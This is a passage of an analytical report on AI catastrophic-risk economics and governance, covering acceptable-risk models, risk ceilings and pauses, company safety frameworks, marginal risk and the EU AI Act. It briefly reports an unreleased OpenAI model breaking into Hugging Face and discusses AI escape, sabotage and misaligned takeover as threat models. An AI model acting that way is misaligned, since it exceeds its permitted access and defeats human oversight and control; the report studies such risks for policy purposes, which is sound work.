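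The timing of the disaster also matters. If AI is certain to cause extinction eventually, Growiec and Prettner would accept it in their baseline case only if extinction were at least 196 years away. If the main danger is that the AI's goals go wrong after 50 years, the acceptable chance of that is about 1.2 percent. This is roughly four times the figure for immediate extinction, because a 3 percent discount rate reduces a loss 50 years away to about 22 percent of its size.

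They also calculate that, even at a risk aversion of 1, avoiding a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. This is less extreme than it sounds because, at 30 percent annual growth, people who gave up that much would be back at today's level of consumption in about seven years.

### Gradual adoption and learning

Other economists study how fast AI should spread while people are still learning about its dangers. Jones reports that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if some of the costs are irreversible.

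Suppose ten industries could each gain $1bn a year from AI for five years, but there is a 20 percent chance that the AI is harmful and does $20bn of permanent damage to every industry that adopts it. The expected net gain per industry is $5bn − $4bn, or $1bn, so adopting it everywhere at once is worth $10bn and would pass an all-or-nothing cost-benefit test. Now suppose that one industry goes first and its experience shows after a year whether the AI is harmful. The other nine lose a year of benefits but adopt the AI only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × $4bn, or $3.2bn, to each. Including the first industry's $1bn, this plan is worth $29.8bn, but the all-or-nothing test would not consider it.

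Joshua Gans has also studied the adoption of technology while society is still learning about its harms. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo consider a regulator that does not know how evidence about a technology's dangers will arrive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that they show a speed limit that adapts over time gives the best worst-case guarantee.

Gradual adoption works in the example because harm can be confined to one industry. It would be much less useful against an AI that could escape from its first user and harm everybody. People would then have to learn about the danger from laboratory tests or milder accidents.

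### A monthly ceiling and a deadline

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts from two promises a regulator might make. The first is to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is to delay no advance in AI by more than a year, since a longer delay could give a rival the lead.

In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. The danger at any moment is

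(danger of operating the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down means more months of operating each model but does not change the danger of the advances themselves, so delay helps mainly if safety research makes use of the time. Nobody knows how productive that research is.

Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If development proceeds at full speed, the group expects AI to go from fully automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at nearly all mental work in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It thinks a system of outside risk assessments and a government cap could cut that chance to about 40 percent. Gan treats this improvement as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate a "fitted" level of research productivity.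 At that level, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. He calls the inputs judgments, not estimates.

Without safety knowledge, the danger of operating the strongest model would be about 57 times the ceiling by the end of the 18 months, so safety research must halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, a company that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as fitted, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

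The policy Gan examines most closely has two stages and leaves customers with nothing for 30 months. For the first year, the company does only safety research. It then develops its models at the original pace, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development uses an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Can it keep both promises? | Loss of customer services over five years |
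|---|---|---|
| 0.5 of the fitted level | No | – |
| 0.6 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the two-stage policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with the 75 percent chance at full speed, but the 75 percent is based on the fitted productivity, at which the two-stage policy would leave only a 2 percent chance. The last row of the table shows a cheaper version of the policy, with 7.5 months of safety research followed by some service to customers, which also leaves an 8 percent chance.

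The 13 percent loss also depends on the period counted. Customers lose all the services they would have had in the first two years, but those services are a small part of the five-year total because AI improves quickly. If the advance took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43 percent.

### The proposed cap of 1 percent a month

Gan's ceiling resembles a proposal in "How to Pace the US Frontier", an article the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. As Gan describes it, the article lists four options for a government. It could pause improvements to the most capable models. It could reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. It could require companies to do their own AI research with models nine months behind the best ones. Finally, it could cap the existential risk from each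 company at, for example, 1 percent a month, and outside assessors would judge the risk.

At a limit of one percent a month, a company would run a 26 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months, and three such companies would together run a chance of about 60 percent. Gan's ceiling is 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. If the risk stayed at that ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. His two-stage policy does much better because it stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

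In Jones's model, letting three companies each run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month would be acceptable only if they brought economic growth of more than 200 percent a year. Capping the risk at that level makes more sense if the alternative is an uncapped race with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Jones compares AI with no AI, while the AI Futures Project compares a capped race with an uncapped one, so a risk can be acceptable by the AI Futures Project's comparison but far too high by Jones's.

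Gan notes that others estimate a much lower risk. A group of forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. His productivity limits stay the same if the full-speed risk is 5 percent, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion, from 4.9 to 0.18 percent a month for all companies combined.

### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

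Regulators could instead fix how companies use their computing power. Gan compares the two approaches to the choice between controlling prices and controlling quantities, which the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974. A tax on pollution fixes what each tonne costs a factory but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a limit fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain.

With AI, a ceiling fixes the monthly danger, so the delay grows if safety research turns out weak. If a rule instead fixes the shares of computing power, the dates are fixed too, and weak research leaves more danger. The table compares two such rules. Under a simple version of the ceiling, a company develops at full speed until it reaches the limit and then slows down. The other rule allows 7.7 percent of computing power for stronger models and reserves 25 percent for safety. Gan adjusts the underlying danger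 so that the risk at full speed is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Catastrophe risk under the ceiling | Delay under fixed shares | Catastrophe risk under fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted level | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

In the last two rows, the ceiling makes catastrophe more likely than having no rule. It keeps each month's danger low, but the company spends so many more months in danger that the total risk rises. This result is fragile, because if Gan leaves the underlying danger unchanged and halves productivity, the ceiling lowers the risk from 94 percent at full speed to 88 percent. Fixed shares can also increase risk, by about 5 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing.

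A regulator could check fixed shares more easily, because it can observe computing power but can only estimate the chance of catastrophe. It would still have to stop companies from labelling ordinary research as safety research, which Gan recognises is difficult.

Weitzman's contrast also applies to the harm-to-cost ratio. A required ratio of 2 sets how harm is weighed against cost but limits neither, so releases A and C get the same verdict although C's harm and cost are a hundred times larger. A risk ceiling limits the harm and lets the cost rise as far as necessary. A limit on how much a developer must sacrifice does the reverse. The best choice depends on whether harm or cost would do more damage if it were much higher than expected.

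### When to pause

Gan also works out the best time for a pause. A month's pause reduces total danger by roughly

knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead − danger of standing still for the month

At the start of the 18 months, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe. A month of research then removes about 0.117 from a total danger of 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the model in use is already dangerous and little is left to protect.

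In a 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers reasons a later pause might be worth more, including that stronger models could make safety research more productive. Gan tests this by assuming that productivity triples over the period and that half of any early knowledge becomes useless for later models. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves to month 9, but waiting until then instead of pausing immediately only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to 27 percent.

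A monthly ceiling on danger can rule out the best date to start a pause. In this version of the model, if the danger may never exceed 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. The best date in that range leaves a 32 percent chance of catastrophe, which is higher than the company would face if it could choose any date.

Bostrom also warns that computing power could build up during a pause and lead to a sudden jump afterwards. In Gan's model this build-up helps, because the company passes through the dangerous stages faster. An early 12-month pause lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if nobody learns anything. But this result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly risk. If haste makes mistakes more likely, the build-up could make the pause harmful.

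### What the models can settle

The largest disagreements are over values and how far to trust evidence from ordinary life. Economists estimate risk aversion from everyday choices, such as how people work and save, but nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in consumption, let alone a risk to the whole species. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their formula uses the same number for people's willingness to move consumption between years and for humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and that the two may be largely unrelated.

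A higher discount rate can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on when extinction would occur. With a risk aversion of 1 and 30 percent growth, Growiec and Prettner calculate that people would accept an 88 percent risk of immediate extinction at a discount rate of 0.2 percent, but only 34 percent at a rate of 5 percent, because patient people care more about the wealth that survivors would enjoy. If extinction comes later, patience makes people more cautious. Without discounting, a future in which people never die out has infinite value, and no finite period of prosperity can compensate for losing it.

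How much risk is acceptable also depends on how one values future people, and growth models can't settle that question. Someone who counts only average wellbeing may use the full discount rate. Someone who adds up everybody's wellbeing should subtract population growth from the rate, so 3 percent becomes 2 percent if the population grows by 1 percent a year. Someone who cares only about people alive today would give much more weight to cures that arrive in time to save them.

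The models can still show that a position is inconsistent. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned chances of doom of about 10 to 25 percent. With a risk aversion of 2 and Jones's value of life, economic growth alone cannot justify a 20 percent risk, since even infinite consumption justifies only 14 percent. Anyone defending a 20 percent risk would have to appeal to longer lives, lower risk aversion or the danger from rivals who would build the AI anyway.

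The disagreement is also much smaller for a short delay than for a permanent ban. Under Growiec and Prettner's formula, with Jones's value of life, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, a year's delay is worthwhile at a risk aversion of 1 if it lowers the chance of immediate extinction by 2 percentage points. At a risk aversion of 1.5 or 2, a reduction of less than 1 point is enough. For a permanent ban, the corresponding cutoffs ranged from 8 to 59 percent. People who disagree about how much to risk for a richer future could therefore agree on a year's delay, provided it lowers the risk by a point or two and does not let a more reckless rival take the lead. Whether a delay would lower the risk that much depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

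## The standards AI companies set for themselves

Economists try to calculate the highest chance of disaster that AI's benefits could justify, but AI companies do not publish such a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and found that none stated the risk the company would accept as a combination of probability and severity. The leading companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do.

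### From a test result to a restriction

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to improve AI. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help.

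Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks it set in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because attackers may find ways around refusals. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Before deciding, it can ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies. The group also considers how reliable the tests were, so the pass marks alone do not determine its decision.

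If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. The company might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users or give access only to trusted customers. If the group finds the safeguards too weak, it can recommend stronger ones or a narrower release. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. The 2025 text did not specify those safeguards and required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them.

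A capability threshold delays a release only while a required safeguard is missing. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and each month of delay costs $1bn. A developer that starts work after a test shows the model has crossed the threshold loses $6bn, while one that started five months earlier loses $1bn. OpenAI says it will start building safeguards early if a model looks likely to cross a threshold.

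### Why the trigger is not a ratio

When the Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards, it considers the model's capabilities, the harm that could result, the strength of the safeguards and the danger that other companies' models already pose. It does not consider the benefits of the release, and nothing in this procedure compares harm with the cost of restricting the model. If the model in release C could help novices make a known biological weapon, it would need the same safeguards whether restricting it cost $1bn or $100bn.

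The trigger is binary, but it doesn't cover the same releases as a required ratio. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In an earlier example, restricting A removed a 10 percent chance of a $21bn disaster, and restricting C removed the same chance of a $2.1 trillion one. Only C's disaster would be severe by this definition, unless A's killed or gravely injured thousands. The framework could therefore apply to C but not to A or B, whereas a required ratio of 2 restricts A and C but not B. OpenAI has other safety measures for smaller harms.

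Costs can still influence the decision, because "sufficiently minimize" isn't defined by a number. Suppose a cheap filter would cut the chance of a severe attack from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and an expensive one would cut it to 0.05 percent. The group would have to decide whether the cheap filter was enough, and OpenAI wants it to recommend measures that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible. The group could weigh cost against risk here without stating a ratio. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online post, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

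### Four companies' frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the July 2026 version of a policy the company first published in 2023. The two frameworks differ most in how they treat benefits.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 text | Anthropic, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
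| Abilities with thresholds | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| When the company must hold a model back | Whenever safeguards do not sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | In two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Do benefits count? | Not among the listed considerations | Yes, the company must explain whether they justify the risks |
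| Does competitors' conduct count? | Yes, under three conditions | Yes |
| Who decides? | The company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases also the board and a separate trust |

Google DeepMind and Meta also use capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues describe the versions in force in 2025. Google DeepMind set "Critical Capability Levels" for areas including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI research. It linked these levels to a heightened risk of severe harm but did not say what that meant. It used a scale from the research organisation RAND to specify how well it should protect a model's weights at each level. Its commitment to stop if safeguards fell short was weaker, scoring no more than 25 percent, compared with 50 percent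 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

Meta started from the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as an automated takeover of a well-protected company network, and worked out which AI abilities could cause them. It promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta might have no duty to stop. Meta also hoped researchers would learn to put numbers on risks and benefits, but its thresholds did not weigh one against the other.

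Google DeepMind scored only 12 percent and Meta 15 percent for governance, which includes how a company makes decisions and who checks them. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear across the industry who had the final say or could veto a release.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold or if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable, which implied a pause if those measures were not ready.

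The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were conditional in principle from the second version on.

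Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company still promises to keep its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights.

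Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has not set a required ratio of benefits to risks, so it has moved from a fixed trigger to weighing each case. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide each case.

Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy is that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. On this argument, a pause would avert less harm and sacrifice more than it seems to. This may well be true, but Anthropic acknowledges that the situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. Outsiders also have no good way to check how much safety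 research a pause would prevent, and Anthropic, which makes the estimate, profits from continuing.

Another reason is that a costly pause gives a company an incentive not to admit that its model has crossed a threshold. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This promise makes it matter less whether the company declares that a model has crossed the threshold, though a report is a much weaker measure than a pause.

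Anthropic also found it too rigid to list the exact safeguards future models would need. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says some of the highest security standards are not currently achievable. If so, a promise to pause until the company met them could mean pausing for years.

Williams and Freund worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends the release would get less attention. Some people also felt misled, because Anthropic had let them believe the promise was binding. Other companies might weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks in return. Anthropic also still sets its own safety goals and judges whether it has met them.

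Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change fairly favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also thought that, without the change, it would have used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its own models added. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That is a good reason not to rely on the old promise, but if commercial pressure would make a company break a promise to pause, it could also distort how the company weighs risks and benefits.

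Anthropic still has two duties to delay. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic must delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

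To count as "highly capable", a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automated research must double the pace of AI progress. Progress here is measured by effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If that normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth in a year.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without restoring the promise. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the company may still pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

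Version 3.4, in July, specified that the threshold for doubling the pace is crossed only if progress overall speeds up. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, but AI tools kept it at 9. The tools would have doubled the pace, since two years at a factor of 3 also gives 9, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

### Marginal risk

Anthropic's argument about competitors depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to a baseline. This is a problem when several developers use each other's models as that baseline.

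Suppose two developers have models that could help terrorists carry out the same attack, which would do $100bn of damage. The chance of an attack is 5 percent if only one model is available and 5.5 percent if both are. Restricting each model costs $1bn.

| Decision | Expected harm averted | Cost of restriction | Harm-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer restricts, the other releases | $0.5bn | $1bn | 0.5 |
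| Both restrict | $5.5bn | $2bn | 2.75 |

If each developer expects the other to release, neither has a duty to restrict at a required ratio of 1 or 2. Each correctly estimates that its own model adds only half a percentage point to the risk, yet together the two models create the entire 5.5 percent risk. Restricting both would be worthwhile at a required ratio of 2, even if losing both models cost people as much as $2.75bn.

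If each developer instead expects the other to hold back, releasing a model would add $5bn of expected harm, so each would have to restrict at a ratio of 5. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help developers reach this result. But the promise applies only with strong evidence that *all* competitors at the same level are careful, so a single careless developer would end the duty to match.

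Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as accounting for risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. In the example, each developer can treat the other's release as unavoidable, although together they could avoid both releases. A regulator that could restrict both models at once should therefore use the joint ratio of 2.75.

The baseline can also rise over time, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a biological weapon with the tools available in 2021, and each year's models add 2 percentage points. If a threshold applied to models that add at least 5 points to the previous year's risk, no model would reach it. If the baseline stayed at 2021 instead, the third year's models would cross the threshold because the risk would have risen by 6 points.

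OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the standard of comparison from shifting as new models are released, but it can require a restriction that achieves little because equally dangerous models are already available. It works better for deciding when to investigate a model than for estimating how much harm a restriction would prevent.

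Both companies limit their use of marginal risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Under these conditions, OpenAI's standards can still fall towards those of the least careful developer, but not all the way.

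If marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. Readers could then see the total risk rising, but the company could still release the model.

### Vague limits on acceptable risk

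Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the AI industry's best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

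Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. xAI gave one of the clearest limits, aiming to prevent attacks that cause more than 100 deaths or $1bn in damage. A's $21bn disaster would exceed that limit if it came from a cyberterrorist attack on critical infrastructure, but it would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Neither company said how likely such a disaster would have to be before it became unacceptable, so nobody can use these figures to calculate how much expected harm either would accept.

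The companies also set no measurable standards for their safeguards, such as a requirement that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to get around a model's refusals succeed. They hedged their promises to pause as well. xAI, for instance, said that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The scores measure only what companies wrote. A company might have excellent safeguards despite a vague document, or ignore a precise one. The criteria come from a proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, so another group might weight them differently. But the finding about risk limits hardly depends on the weights, since no framework specified an acceptable probability of severe harm. The study predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which addresses one of the study's criticisms by requiring an overall assessment of risk but still sets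 no numerical limit.

### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from tests and expert assessments on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical, its highest threshold, in cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

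OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards throughout training: the early evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face, which another unreleased OpenAI model had carried out. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

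OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed, and says OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

The threshold explains some of this. OpenAI had defined Critical ability more than a year earlier, and it treated Astra differently because the model might have that ability. It announced its concern 25 days before the designation, while it was still uncertain. A developer that took precautions only after a model had clearly crossed the threshold would have started later.

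But OpenAI still had to decide what would be safe enough, because the 2025 text required safeguards for a Critical model without specifying them. The company was still rewriting the framework eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. The threshold also does not fully explain the training pause, because the Hugging Face break-in was an incident and not a test result. The pause covered only some training and lasted two weeks, while the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards.

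OpenAI chose a graduated response, releasing Astra with stronger safeguards rather than releasing it without further protection or withholding it. This is consistent with the framework, under which even a Critical model may go on sale if its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI could also have reached the decision by weighing risks against benefits, but the framework does not require it to publish such a comparison. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what ratio of risk to benefit, if any, would have led it to withhold the model.

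### Anthropic's pause in November

Scripps News reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company had dropped its promise to pause about nine months earlier. WPXI also reported that Anthropic had delayed training its latest model over safety concerns. Version 3.4 of the policy required Anthropic to delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. Unless one of them had arisen, Anthropic was pausing by choice, as version 3.1 had explicitly said it could.

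These decisions are some evidence that a company may stop without having promised to, and that Williams and Freund were too pessimistic about whether Anthropic would ever pause. They do not show that Anthropic would have stopped when the old policy required it to. Outside the two situations, the policy also sets no level of risk at which a voluntary pause should begin or end, so customers, rivals and the people at risk have to rely on Anthropic's judgement about when it is safe to resume.

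## The standards lawmakers set for AI developers

A company that voluntarily pauses deployment can resume whenever it chooses. A law can remove that choice if it specifies when a restriction is mandatory and whether a developer may refuse because the restriction would cost too much. Of the main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York, only the European one expressly empowers a regulator to restrict a general-purpose model. The American laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents.

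### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This presumption applies to a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations but not to one trained with 0.9 × 10^25, although their abilities may hardly differ.

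A developer can still release a model that crosses this line, but must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission may add a model that falls below the line. The Commission must also update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. The threshold therefore selects models for scrutiny, and misclassifying one results in an unnecessary or missing assessment rather than a blocked release.

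### Acceptable risk under the Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail about how much risk is too much. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives more. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign it must show compliance in some other way.

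Companies that sign the Code promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, a company must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. If necessary, it must also limit the release, withhold the model or recall one already on sale.

The Code's rule for acceptable risk is yes-or-no, but each company decides what "acceptable" means. For each main risk, the company sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It also describes the safeguards each tier would need and explains why they would keep the risk acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability of a disaster and no harm-to-cost ratio, so two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about release A.

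The Code does not list the developer's losses or the public's benefits among the considerations for judging whether a risk is acceptable. A developer that found the risks of C unacceptable could not justify releasing it by pointing to the $100bn cost of restriction. A developer could still consider benefits earlier, when it chooses its tiers. The Code also encourages precise safeguards, such as ones that reduce the danger of biological weapons without making a model unduly less useful in medicine.

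Companies must add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, safeguards that people get around, and improvements after the assessment. Suppose a tier begins when a model succeeds in 50 percent of attempts at a dangerous task. If the test might understate the success rate by 10 percentage points and better software tools might soon add 15, the company could treat 25 percent as its limit. The margin grows with the uncertainty and always makes the limit stricter. Kaivanto's model, by contrast, sometimes yields a more lenient cutoff when evidence is poor and dangerous models are rare.

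Other parts of the Code are graded too. The Act requires measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, so developers must test more dangerous models more closely and keep fuller records on them. Small companies may submit less detailed reports. But the duty to protect a model from theft has an all-or-nothing exemption based on marginal risk. The duty does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

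Before a release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company does not need the office's approval to release the model, but the report makes it harder for the company to change its reasoning later, because the regulator will already have the original.

### The Commission's power to restrict a model

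The European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", according to its *Article 93* page. It can also request safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk. The AI Office may discuss the problem with the company first, and the Commission can make any safeguards the company offers legally binding. Article 93 does not specify what level of risk would justify a restriction.

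A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when it sets the fine, so the amount can vary even if whether a breach occurred is a yes-or-no question.

The maximum fine can still be too low to deter a company. For a developer with a turnover of $20bn, it would be $0.6bn, which is three times what the developer would lose by restricting A but only 3 percent of what it would lose by restricting C. A developer concerned only with the fine would restrict A but not C, even though the expected harm from C is a hundred times greater. In practice, lawsuits and damage to their reputation would give developers further reasons to obey.

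### Proportionality in restrictions and tests

The Commission must follow the EU principle of proportionality. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) divides this principle into three requirements. A measure must be suitable, meaning it serves a legitimate aim with at least some minimum effect. It must be necessary, meaning no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It must also be balanced, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

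The balancing test for a restriction resembles the gross disproportion test in British safety law. A restriction would still pass if its cost were slightly above its benefit, and nobody has said how large the difference must be for it to fail. Restricting A, B or C would pass easily, because the harm each restriction averts is greater than its cost.

The Commission could find it harder to show that a delay is necessary. It could not order a three-month delay of A if a filter costing $0.1bn would avert the same $2.1bn of harm. If the filter would avert only $1.9bn, the delay could still be necessary because it would be more effective, but it would cost $0.9bn more than the filter to avert another $0.2bn of harm. Whether the delay is balanced might then depend on whether the Commission compares it with doing nothing or with using the filter.

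Mougan and colleagues apply the principle to the tests developers must run, not to restrictions on release. Their paper follows workshops held by the AI Office. Several of them work there, but they write in a personal capacity. They would judge a test's suitability by whether it is realistic, responds to changes in a model's ability, addresses the risk in question and meets scientific standards of measurement. The burden of a test includes money, computing power, staff time and interference with the company's business.

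One example is a criminal who uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests for this risk, shows the model the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is probably not dangerous in this way, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the work of a security expert and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require the cheapest test first and demand the others only if the results are worrying or unclear.

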